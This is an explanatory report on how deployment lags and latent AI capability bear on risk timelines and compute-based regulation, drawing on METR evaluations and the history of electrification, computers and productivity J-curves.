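# Deployment lags and latent capability in AI risk timelines and governance thresholds

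## What deployment lags and latent capability are

A deployment lag is the time between when a technology can do something and when people use it widely enough to have large effects. Latent capability is an ability that a trained AI model does not yet show, but that someone can bring out or add at a small fraction of what the model cost to train. Both affect estimates of when AI systems become dangerous. They also matter for legislation, because lawmakers have to decide which systems to regulate before anyone knows everything those systems can do.

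Research on the two delays seems to suggest very different speeds of change. Economic historians find that even very powerful technologies take decades to change an economy. *General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) dates electricity's arrival in American industry to 1894 and finds that productivity began to rise only after 1915. AI researchers find that a finished model can be improved a great deal within months, and cheaply. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques applied after a model's main training. According to Epoch AI, a research group that took part in the study, some of these techniques improve a model by the same amount as increasing its training computation 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost.

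Taken alone, the historians' findings would lead a reader to expect AI's large effects, including harmful ones, to come slowly and with plenty of warning. The AI researchers' findings, also taken alone, would raise the worry that a model which passed its safety tests in spring might fail them by winter. Both could be right, because the historians measure changes in an economy and the AI researchers measure changes in a model.

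The historians' work concerns general-purpose technologies. A general-purpose technology spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Jovanovic and Rousseau take these criteria from the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, and point out that most technologies meet each of them to some degree, so the label marks a difference of degree and not of kind. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which has nothing to do with OpenAI's models of that name.)

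Complementary investment is the spending on buildings, processes, skills and organisation that a new technology needs before it pays off. Around 1900, for instance, textile mills often replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept driving their looms from the same shafts, partly because electrifying a whole plant cost much more.

### How developers make a model and run it

A modern AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers set these numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base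 model, which has absorbed a great deal but is often hard to use.

Post-training comes next. The developer may fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, or may use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The developer then joins the model to other software, often including a scaffold, which organises the model's steps, memory and tools so that it can work through a long task. ChatGPT, for example, is a product that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and filters.

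Inference is the process of running a trained model, which happens each time somebody uses it. The weights normally stay fixed, but many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer and do better with more computation for those steps. The same model's performance can therefore depend on how much its user is willing to pay per question.

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model's performance after the main training run. The term can be confusing because it covers both the developer's own post-training and later additions by outsiders, such as a better prompt or a new scaffold written two years after release.

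### Why training computation became a stand-in for capability

The unit of computation in all this work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the computation that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. A chip that performed a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that now appears in law. A hundred thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days.

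Regulators took an interest in training computation because of scaling laws, which link it to a model's performance. As developers increase computation, along with data and the number of parameters, the model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly, and models with lower error tend to be better at real tasks. Training computation is also practical to regulate. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it afterwards. Since very large runs cost millions of dollars, a rule that applies only to them does not affect universities and small companies.

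The same article describes the weaknesses. Error falls smoothly, but abilities do not always improve smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Better algorithms also have the same effect as doubling the computing budget about every nine months, so a fixed quantity of FLOP produces more capability each year. There is also no agreed way to count FLOP. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, though the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning. The usual count also excludes inference compute, the computation used when people run the model. It is tiny for a single question, but across all the users of a popular system it can exceed the training total by several orders of magnitude.

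These defects were tolerable while most progress came from larger pre-training runs, but they are harder to tolerate now. Bengio and colleagues find that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The usual count stops at the end of pre-training, so it misses these later improvements.

### Three gaps that people confuse

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model shows in a test and what it could show today if someone used the best existing methods on it. Elicitation is the work of closing that gap. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a statement about what a model can do is really a statement about a test set-up if it doesn't explain how the testers elicited the performance.

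METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how much post-training and better tooling improved GPT-4's performance as an agent. It used 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a faulty server or building a small web service. The base model, in a simple scaffold and with an example to imitate, succeeded on 5% of them. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after post-training, succeeded on 30% in the same kind of scaffold. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent draft eight possible actions at every step while a second model picked the best. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Testing only the base model would have badly underrated GPT-4, though METR had spent no more than a day or two on prompting the base model and thought more effort would have narrowed the difference.

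METR's numbers are not enough to tell whether OpenAI's post-training uncovered an ability or created one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* offers some reason to think that models often have the ability already. It reports that fine-tuning as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance that the untuned model lacked. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new skill. More plausibly, they activate one that the model learned in pre-training. But half is the best case, and the rest of the missing performance may have a different explanation.

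The enhancement gap is the difference between what a model could do now with every existing method and what it will be able to do with later ones. Testers can't narrow it by working harder, as they can with the elicitation gap, because the technique that would close it does not exist yet.

Reasoning models are the obvious case. In March 2024, METR tentatively concluded that it was not easy to improve a well-tuned model's performance much further, although it expected substantial headroom to remain. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) recall in *Position* that extra computation at inference did little for the models of that time. Reinforcement learning then made models better at using that computation, and the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. A tester could have measured the elicitation gap correctly in March without foreseeing these gains.

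People argue past each other when they confuse the elicitation gap with the enhancement gap. *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies race to the next model before they have studied the current one, and so leave large abilities untapped. One commenter answered that the elicitation gap had probably shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because large-scale reinforcement learning already brings out most of what is easy to reach. Another asked for an example of something useful that current models could do but nobody was getting them to do. The author replied that in three years people would know far more about what to do with models than they do now. That may well be true, but it concerns the enhancement gap, and the commenter had asked about elicitation. A third commenter distinguished the two, doubting that better scaffolds would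 change much but taking the rise of reasoning models as a sign that post-training had more untapped potential than expected.

Latent capability covers both gaps, but only if developing the ability takes few additional resources. That is no longer a safe assumption about post-training as a whole, which Goemans and colleagues describe as increasingly resource-intensive. A participant in the LessWrong discussion said xAI used about as much computation on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. An ability that takes as much computation to develop as the original model is not latent in any useful sense.

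The deployment gap is the difference between what a model can do and what people use it for. The deployment lag is the time this gap takes to close. The obstacle is outside the model, in firms, hospitals and ministries that have not yet made the complementary investments, so a laboratory test of the model will not detect it.

### "Capability overhang"

Writers have used the phrase "capability overhang" for all three gaps. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 321*, applied it to GPT-4 in the week of its release, meaning that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew everything the model could already do. This is roughly the elicitation gap, although Clark expected the discoveries to take years, and new techniques also arrive over that time. Goemans and colleagues use the phrase for the difference in performance between base models and their enhanced states, and want researchers to forecast that difference.

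OpenAI uses "capability overhang" to mean the deployment gap, but its definition changed within a single month. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts what AI tools can do with how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* (OpenAI, 2026) contrasts what the systems can do with the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. In *How countries can end the capability overhang*, Osborne (2026) describes a gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else. These are different quantities, because if everyone used AI equally badly, Osborne's gap would vanish and the other two would remain.

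OpenAI's main statistic fits Osborne's version best. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much of the model's reasoning as the median user, measured by the amount of intermediate text the model generates. The average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much as the typical subscriber. OpenAI concedes that this comparison between users does not measure the limit of what the tools can do. It also does not explain why most people use so much less than the heavy users. The analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison (2026) quotes, suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product does not clearly fit a market. Slow learning or a weak product would produce the same sevenfold difference.

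### One invented model

Suppose a company trains a model called Heron with 2×10^25 FLOP. Before release, its testers give Heron a hundred pieces of software, each with a hidden security flaw, and a plain instruction to find it. Heron finds 20 of the flaws. Another team gets Heron to find 45 by using better prompts and debugging tools that were available to anyone that week, so the elicitation gap was 25 flaws.

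Nine months later, a university group publishes a scaffold in which several copies of Heron check one another's work, and someone fine-tunes Heron on a small collection of past flaws. The fine-tuning takes 10^23 FLOP, half a percent of the compute used in the original training run. With both changes, Heron finds 70. The enhancement gap at release was another 25, which nobody could have measured at the time.

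Of a thousand software companies that could use Heron to check their code, thirty do so routinely. The rest have nobody to sort through the findings, have no room for another check in their release schedule, or have lawyers who will not let an outside system read the source code. This difference between potential and actual use is the deployment gap, and improving Heron would not necessarily close it.

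When the risk from Heron arrives depends on how the harm would happen. If it requires most companies to hand their systems over to the model, the date depends on how fast the number doing so grows from thirty to several hundred. If one capable attacker is enough, the number of companies hardly matters, and the important date is the day the number of flaws Heron could find rose from 45 to 70. Heron also raises the question of what should trigger regulation. By the measure of a law that counts training computation, Heron barely changed in those nine months, from 2.00 to 2.01×10^25 FLOP, while the number of flaws it was known to find went from 20 to 70.

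## How long electricity and computers took to raise productivity

In the invented case of Heron, thirty of a thousand software companies used the model routinely. How fast the others follow depends mostly on the companies themselves, and the best historical evidence on that comes from electricity and computers. In the late 1980s, economists could not explain why computers had done so little for productivity. The economic historian Paul David replied in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 could have made the same complaint about the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current.

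### Four decades of electrification

Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, the first commercial central power station in the United States, began supplying customers on 4 September 1882, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) gives a slightly earlier date, 1881, for Edison's first stations.

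Factories began using electric power almost at once, but on a tiny scale. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates the first electrically driven factory machinery to about 1883. In 1889, steam engines, water wheels and electric motors in American manufacturing had a combined capacity of 5.8 million horsepower. Electric motors accounted for about 15,000 horsepower of this, over a quarter of it in printing and publishing. By the end of the First World War, electricity drove about half of all factory machinery, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003).

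| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | Devine |
| 1899 | just under 5% | Devine |
| 1904 | 11% | David |
| 1909 | 25% | Devine |
| 1919 | just over 50% | David and Wright |
| 1929 | about 78% | Devine |

Electricity supplied only 5% of factory power 17 years after the Pearl Street power station opened, and it took 37 years to reach half.

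Homes were no quicker to adopt electricity. Only 3% of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), as reported in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023). Jovanovic and Rousseau put the share of households with an electrical connection at nearly 70% by 1929. Both figures are estimates, because the census did not ask about home lighting until 1940, when 78.7% of occupied homes had electric light.

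### From one long shaft to a motor on every machine

These figures count motors. They don't show what factories did with them, and most of the productivity story is there.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned iron or steel line shafts, usually three inches thick, which hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shafts to shorter shafts, and from those to the machines. According to Devine, the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done. The whole network turned all day even if few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a room or the entire plant.

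The first electric factories kept all of this except the engine, which they replaced with an electric motor to turn the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing pulleys. The owners gained cheap water power, carried by overhead wires from a dam upriver, but almost nothing changed inside the mill.

Group drive came next, in the 1890s. Factories divided their machines into groups and gave each group a short shaft with its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps forty workshops. Each workshop could start and stop independently, and its shafts could run in any direction, so managers could put related machines together. Coal consumption typically fell by 20 to 25%, but energy made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a unit of output, so the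 savings would cut total costs by less than 1%.

Unit drive gave every machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. It usually cost somewhat more to install than group drive. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so the motors' combined capacity was often five to seven times that of the single motor needed to drive the group. The savings came from the building and the flow of work. Without overhead shafts, machines could stand in the order that materials passed through them, and cranes could reach any part of the floor. David and Wright add that firms could now build light, single-storey plants laid out in a line, where materials moved faster and more reliably.

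In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, wrote that manufacturers using electric drive reported 20 or 30% more output, sometimes better, from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were early adopters speaking to an audience of engineers, and the average factory probably did worse. Still, the gain they described was many times larger than any possible saving on coal. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works claimed he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

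Engineers understood unit drive, the better design, about twenty years before most factories had it. By 1904, according to Devine, most observers expected unit drive to become standard for nearly all large tools. But group drive remained a major form of electric drive through the First World War and still had vigorous defenders in 1926.

### Why factories waited

David and Wright attribute most of the delay to old factories that still worked. An owner who had already paid for a serviceable steam-powered plant compared its running costs with the full cost of a new building and equipment. A new plant could be much better and still not be worth its price. Many owners compromised by adding electric motors to their existing plants, which increased their spending on capital without changing how anyone worked.

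Expertise was also scarce. In the 1990 article, which Pethokoukis quotes, David observes that the principles of the new factory were clear enough, but somebody had to work out the details for many kinds of plant in many places. That required experienced factory architects and electrical engineers, who could get the experience only by building such plants.

The price of electricity also mattered. David finds that the real price of electric power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year in the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Around 1900, most factory motors ran on electricity the factories generated themselves. Cheap purchased power came only with large central stations and regional networks. These required political changes as well as engineering, because utilities could not raise capital on a regional scale until they were free of regulation by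 individual towns.

Some firms kept their old buildings and so failed to use a technology that was ready, while others couldn't buy cheap current and had to wait for the technology to improve. The 37 years from Pearl Street to the halfway mark include both delays, so they overstate how long firms took to reorganise once electricity was good enough. The First World War may also have lengthened this period, since David and Wright suspect that it held back investment in new factories.

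### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity, which is output relative to the combined input of capital and labour, rises when a factory gets more out of the same machines and hours. David and Wright report that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade it rose by about 76% in manufacturing, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming. In the data Devine reproduces, manufacturers produced 64% more in 1929 than in 1919, with 8% more capital and 5% fewer hours of work.

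Productivity growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major groups of manufacturing industries, and the exception, transport equipment, had already had a decade of extraordinary productivity growth. A speedup this broad must have had a cause that reached almost every factory, rather than a few inventions in a few industries, and electrification is the obvious candidate.

The timing fits, but timing alone is weak evidence. David points out that, as a matter of algebra, a cost-saving technology has its greatest effect on productivity growth only after adoption passes 50%. Suppose that switching cuts a factory's costs by a fraction s, and that the share of factories that have switched, f, follows the usual S-shaped curve. Productivity growth is then proportional to f(1 − f)/(1 − sf). The numerator peaks when half the factories have switched, but the denominator keeps shrinking, so growth peaks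 a little later, at about 54% adoption if switching saves a quarter of costs. This calculation doesn't assume that anyone redesigned a factory, so a surge would start around the halfway mark even if electricity had simply been a cheaper fuel.

David's comparison between industries is better evidence for the importance of redesign. He distinguished secondary motors, which drive tools and machines on the factory floor, from the engines and motors that supply a plant's power. The spread of secondary motors, a proxy for unit drive, was strongly associated with the productivity surge of 1919 to 1929 and had a far larger effect than the spread of electric power itself. David and Wright also find that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, and that this relationship strengthened over the decade. A sceptic could answer that thriving industries build new factories,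 and that any factory built in the 1920s would have had unit drive. The correlation can't entirely separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings. That may not matter much for estimating a deployment lag, since new buildings were part of what was needed for electricity to raise productivity.

However, other changes besides electrification also reached nearly every factory. Immigration from Europe had averaged more than a million people a year in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted it, and laws passed in 1921 and 1924 ended it on a mass scale. After 1920, industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

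David and Wright argue that the new labour market and the new factories reinforced each other. A plant in which materials move quickly from one machine to the next is easy to disrupt, so it benefits more from reliable, long-serving employees. A motor on each machine also gives its operator more room to specialise and use judgement. Output per unit of capital and output per hour of work rose together across industries, whereas they should have moved in opposite directions if firms had merely been replacing expensive workers with machines.

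Britain offers a partial check, because its manufacturers also electrified between the wars and its real labour costs rose about as fast as America's between 1913 and 1924. But total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, which was three times its rate before 1914 but well under half the American rate in the 1920s. David and Wright think American managers had more practice in adapting to high wages, and that American high schools produced recruits whom factories could easily train. In Britain the old apprenticeships were in decline and nothing had replaced them. David and Wright rightly don't attribute the whole gap to these differences, because British industry was also struggling with an overvalued pound and the loss of export markets. Even so, electrification evidently raised productivity by very different amounts in different conditions.

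### Computers and Solow's paradox

In July 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize in economics that year, remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The productivity figures were poor enough that economists began to research the puzzle. David reports that total factor productivity in the United States grew by about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but by only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Growth had hardly recovered by the mid-1990s.

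David answered that the economy was still early in a long transition, an idea economists later developed into the productivity J-curve. In 1979 computers provided only 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from all their durable equipment. The share rose to 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990, so when Solow spoke, computers had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1900.

The computers' share rose by 26.4% a year from 1979 to 1997, close to the 26.2% annual rise in the share of secondary motors in factory power from 1899 to 1914. The match is less impressive because the computer data stop in 1992 and David extrapolated the last five years. David does not rely on the match either, and warns that statistical similarities of this kind are usually just coincidences.

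The parallel with electrification is more convincing in how offices used computers. Many companies bought personal computers but kept their mainframes, often using the PCs as terminals and leaving most of the PCs' capacity idle. As with group drive, they added new capital on top of old and changed little about how people worked. Personal computers also replaced machines built for one job, such as the dedicated word processor. They were more flexible but created new chores. Writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers and technical support, and David suspects that in some offices the letter ended up costing more. Firms rarely measured this, so nobody knows how common it was.

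American productivity growth accelerated after 1995. In 2000 David reported that growth in output per hour had returned to around 2% a year, but added that many economists still thought this might be temporary. The faster growth lasted about a decade, and from the mid-2000s productivity growth fell to roughly half its boom rate.

The fading is a problem for using electricity as a template. David and Wright treat the 1920s as the start of an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. Jovanovic and Rousseau, writing near the peak of the computer boom, expected growth in the first half of the twenty-first century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. They also discuss the scepticism of the economist Robert Gordon, who argued that information technology did not measure up to electricity. The first two decades of the century supported Gordon's view. Those who drew the analogy with the dynamo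 were right to expect a productivity gain when many economists had given up on one, but the analogy was a poor guide to how large the gain would be or how long it would last.

### Which spread faster

Jovanovic and Rousseau date the electricity and computer eras by the same rule. An era begins when the technology reaches 1% in the median industry, measured as a share of horsepower for electricity and of the capital stock for computers and software. By this rule, the electricity era began in 1894 and the computer era in 1971. An era ends when adoption levels off, which electricity did around 1929, after 35 years. Computers had been spreading for more than thirty years when the data ended in the early 2000s, and showed no sign of levelling off. The rise in electricity's share had stopped accelerating by about 1905, eleven years into its era, while the rise in computers' share kept accelerating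 until about 1997, 26 years into theirs.

Electricity also spread more evenly across sectors than computers did. Six of the 62 sectors in the computer data had more than 5% of their capital in computers and software by 1975, while others did not adopt them in earnest until after 1985. Households adopted personal computers about as quickly as they had adopted electricity.

If falling prices were what mattered most, computers should have spread much faster than they did. Relative to consumer prices, electricity became about 10 times cheaper over the twentieth century, or roughly 2% a year, while computers became about 10,000 times cheaper in the four decades after 1960, or roughly 21% a year.

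Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that the collapse in computer prices may itself have slowed adoption, since a buyer who waited a year got a far better machine for the same money. They also think the main barrier for households was learning to use a computer, which cheaper chips don't speed up, whereas the main barrier to electricity had been getting a wire to the house.

The fall in computer prices may also overstate how much cheaper computing became. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, including software, fell 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, more slowly than electricity prices fell from 1912 to 1920. Jack Triplett, another economist, objected that this estimate misses much of the improvement. David sides with Sichel, arguing that programs had grown so large that a faster processor did not mean faster work, and that many of their features went unused.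 If David is right, the two technologies became cheaper to use at fairly similar rates, and their similar speed of adoption is less puzzling. Either way, the steep fall in hardware prices did not bring a correspondingly short lag.

### How much weight the two cases can bear

The length of a lag depends on the starting date chosen. Electricity took 40 years to reach the productivity surge of 1919 if one counts from Edison's lamp of 1879, but 25 if one counts from 1894, when Jovanovic and Rousseau's electricity era begins. Computers took 43 years to reach the acceleration of 1995 if one counts from 1952, when a mainframe predicted the winner of the presidential election, but 24 if one counts from the microprocessor of 1971. The two technologies have similar lags if one picks early dates for both or late dates for both, but the choice changes the estimate by 15 years for electricity and 19 for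 computers. Adoption rates for AI raise the same difficulty, since one can date its arrival to a laboratory result or to the first product that ordinary people used.

Part of the delay may also reflect errors in measuring output. Official price indexes tend to miss some of the gain from new and improved goods, so output is understated. An official American commission concluded in the 1990s that the consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. David calculates that adding 0.6 to 1.1 points to growth in total factor productivity between 1966 and 1989 would raise it to between 0.64% and 1.14% a year, still short of the earlier 1.4%. This correction is generous because it assumes that statisticians started making the error only in 1966. The growth of services, whose output is hard to measure, accounts for only about 12% of the slowdown.

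David gives more weight to the mismeasurement caused by new products. By a rough calculation, new products rose from about 9% to about 46% of what an average American supermarket stocked between 1975 and 1992, and computers helped make that variety possible. Such changes make a technology's benefits harder to measure. David and Wright note that this was also true of electricity, because output figures largely missed the gain in safety when electric lamps replaced gas. Mismeasurement probably does not explain away the delay, but it does mean that both technologies were changing people's lives before productivity statistics showed it. A lag taken from those statistics therefore overstates how long a technology takes to first have large effects.

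Two technologies in one country are a small and non-random sample. Economists study electricity and computers because they turned out to matter, which leaves out promising technologies that never paid off. Adding more cases is not straightforward, since David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown so long that history may be too short to contain them all. They also deny that the dynamo's history can forecast how fast computers will spread, which depends on decisions that firms and governments have yet to make.

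Evidence from more countries suggests that lags have been getting shorter. In a 2010 study, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted each of 15 technologies over two centuries. The average lag between invention and adoption was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies. But this lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, which can be long before most firms there use it well.

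Countries that adopted electricity later could do so faster, as Britain and Japan did between the wars. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan moved faster still, and by 1930 its industry had gone further in the switch to electric power than American industry, using technology borrowed entirely from abroad. Many of its small workshops had never mechanised, so they had no steam-driven plant to protect, and small electric motors let them go straight from hand looms to power looms. It is less certain whether productivity rose on the same schedule. The estimates that David and Wright prefer show growth in Japanese manufacturing almost doubling in the 1920s, to 4.3% a year, but an older set shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after.

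## How complementary investment delays the payoff

A factory that reorganized around electric motors had to pay for the new layout, retraining and weeks of lost production before it had any extra output to sell. National statisticians count the motors and the building as investment, but they treat most of the other spending as running costs. Yet that spending creates what economists call intangible capital, which the firm will use for years. This capital includes redesigned processes, trained staff, usable data and managers who know how to run the new system.

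*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) presents a model in which this gap in the statistics makes a general-purpose technology look disappointing at first. While firms are building intangible capital, some of their workers and machines produce things that the statistics miss, so measured productivity is too low. Later, the intangible capital helps produce goods that the statistics do count, and measured productivity is too high because the capital itself is still left out. Plotted over time, the error dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

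### The formula

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its causes. The standard version is:

g(Y) = (rK/Y) × g(K) + (wN/Y) × g(N) + g(A)

Here g( ) means the growth rate of whatever is in the brackets. Y is measured output, K is the stock of buildings and equipment, and N is the quantity of labour. A unit of capital earns r and a unit of labour earns w, so capital's share of income is rK/Y and labour's is wN/Y. A is total factor productivity, which nobody observes directly. Statisticians calculate g(A) by subtracting the other terms from output growth, so it includes the effect of anything they have left out.

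Now let H be the stock of intangible capital, R the income it earns in a year, and I the value of the new intangible capital that firms create in that year. The full equation has two more terms:

g(Y) = (rK/Y) × g(K) + (wN/Y) × g(N) + (R/Y) × g(H) − (I/Y) × g(I) + g(A)

The standard method omits both of them, so:

measured g(A) = true g(A) + (R/Y) × g(H) − (I/Y) × g(I)

This is the simplest version that Brynjolfsson and colleagues give, with the symbols relabelled. Early on, intangible investment grows fast while the stock of intangible capital earns almost nothing, so measured growth falls below true growth. When investment levels off and the stock starts to earn, measured growth rises above true growth. In the long run, investment and the stock grow at the same rate and the error in the growth rate disappears, although firms still own the intangible capital.

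### An invented firm over five years

Suppose a firm's workers and machines can make 100 units of goods a year. For three years, the firm diverts some of those workers and machines to redesigning how it works. Each unit of effort creates one unit of intangible capital, which adds a quarter of a unit to the firm's annual capacity from the following year. Nothing wears out, and the number of workers and machines stays the same.

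| Year | Intangible investment | Intangible capital at start of year | Goods produced | Growth in measured productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 90 | −10.0% |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 82.5 | −8.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 97.5 | +18.2% |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 110 | +12.8% |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 110 | 0% |

True productivity never changes in this example. The firm makes more because it has more capital, but a statistician who can't see that capital records a slump in productivity followed by a boom. In year 3, intangible capital triples from 10 to 30. The year before, it earned 2.5, equal to 3.03% of the output of 82.5, so the first missing term is 3.03% × 200%, or 6.1%. Intangible investment halves from 20 to 10. It was 24.2% of output the year before, so the second term is 24.2% × 50%, or 12.1%. The two terms together account for the whole 18.2%.

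The firm gives up 30 units of goods over the first three years and gains 10 a year after that. Ignoring interest, it breaks even at the end of year 6.

### How much intangible capital there is

Since company accounts leave out most intangible capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its recorded assets, they attribute the difference to intangible capital and to the cost of installing new assets quickly. Among listed American firms from 1961 to 2017, each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with roughly two to three dollars of market value, compared with almost exactly one dollar for each dollar of ordinary assets.

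Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had no comparable firm-level data for computers and relied on an earlier estimate of about $12 of market value per dollar of computer capital, with a standard error of $4. The published version of their paper, *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), concludes that adjusting for intangibles related to hardware and software would put American total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level by the end of 2017.

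The 2018 draft gave higher figures, but they show how software and hardware differ. Assuming $10 of market value per dollar invested, the draft put the understatement of productivity at 18.2% for software and 4.4% for hardware. Because hardware investment had slowed, official figures were overstating productivity growth by about 0.2 percentage points a year by 2016, as the model predicts late in a J-curve. Software's dip began in the 1990s and was still deepening. Research spending came with large intangible assets, but it caused almost no error because it had grown so steadily.

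These corrections don't explain why American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In the draft, official growth fell from 1.63% a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40% in 2005–2017. Corrected growth fell more, from 2.53% to 0.85%, because intangible investment had hidden more growth during the boom than afterwards.

The larger weakness is the reliance on share prices. These reflect the profits investors expect, so the method's estimate of intangible capital depends partly on how confident investors are that a payoff will come. In a bubble, the method will greatly overestimate intangible capital. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") (冯, 2026) reports that seven large American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value on a single day in July 2026, though their processes and their staff's skills presumably changed little that day.

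### AI in American factories

In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues looked for a J-curve inside individual firms without using share prices. They used a Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021, and separate records of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017, with growth figures up to 2021. The AI they studied predates chatbots and includes machine vision that inspects products for defects and software that helps schedule maintenance.

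McElheran and colleagues estimated the dip for plants and firms whose AI use was one standard deviation higher. Among plants similar in size, industry, equipment, management and other digital technology, the heavier user had 1.33% lower total factor productivity. They also compared each firm with itself over time and found that productivity fell by about 2%, assuming that practically none of the firms used AI in 2012.

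The third estimate is a fall of about 44%. It compares plants whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not, and assumes that such expertise affects productivity only through the use of AI. The estimate applies only to plants that adopted AI because they happened to have the skills, about 3% of the sample. Many of these had poorly digitised operations and were some distance from headquarters. It excludes plants that would have adopted AI regardless, which were probably better prepared, so 44% would be a badly misleading estimate of AI's typical effect on a factory's productivity.

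The evidence for the rising part of the curve is thinner. Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. That last figure is small compared with the dip of about 2%. The two figures measure productivity differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the average adopter had regained its lost productivity. McElheran and colleagues could not identify when adoption becomes beneficial. They also warn that the growth figures are probably too favourable, partly because the figures cover only firms that survived.

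The study also finds that the dip is more than a measurement error. Plants that adopted AI had lower profits, but they also accumulated more half-finished goods, which suggests that production was running less smoothly. The lower profits alone would not show this, because accountants deduct the cost of training and redesign whether or not it creates an asset. Some of these factories seem to have produced less, whereas in the model of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, a firm in the dip is mostly producing things that aren't measured.

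### Why the complements take so long

Many changes benefit a firm only if it makes other changes too. Predictive software, for example, is more useful to a plant that makes goods for stock, because such a plant depends on forecasts. A plant that makes goods to order typically keeps little inventory and depends on its workers to notice problems and respond. If it installs predictive software, it may also have to change its inventory, routines and workers' tasks, and the old and new systems interfere with each other until it has finished. In plants at least 25 years old, McElheran and colleagues find that adopting AI led managers to abandon practices such as having shop-floor workers review performance figures. The loss of such practices could account for about half of the fall in productivity at those plants.

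Firms can't avoid the wait by investing everything at once because, in the model, each extra unit of investment in a given year reduces output by more than the one before. This is consistent with the disruption a company faces when it retrains half its staff in one month.

Rivals also share in the gains. A company that spends two years working out how to run a warehouse with AI can't stop its managers from taking that knowledge to a competitor, so every company has some reason to let another go first. A large firm keeps more of the benefit. McElheran and colleagues estimate that plants without AI had about 40% higher output per worker if other plants in the same firm used it. This estimate uses the same method as the 44% figure and calls for the same caution.

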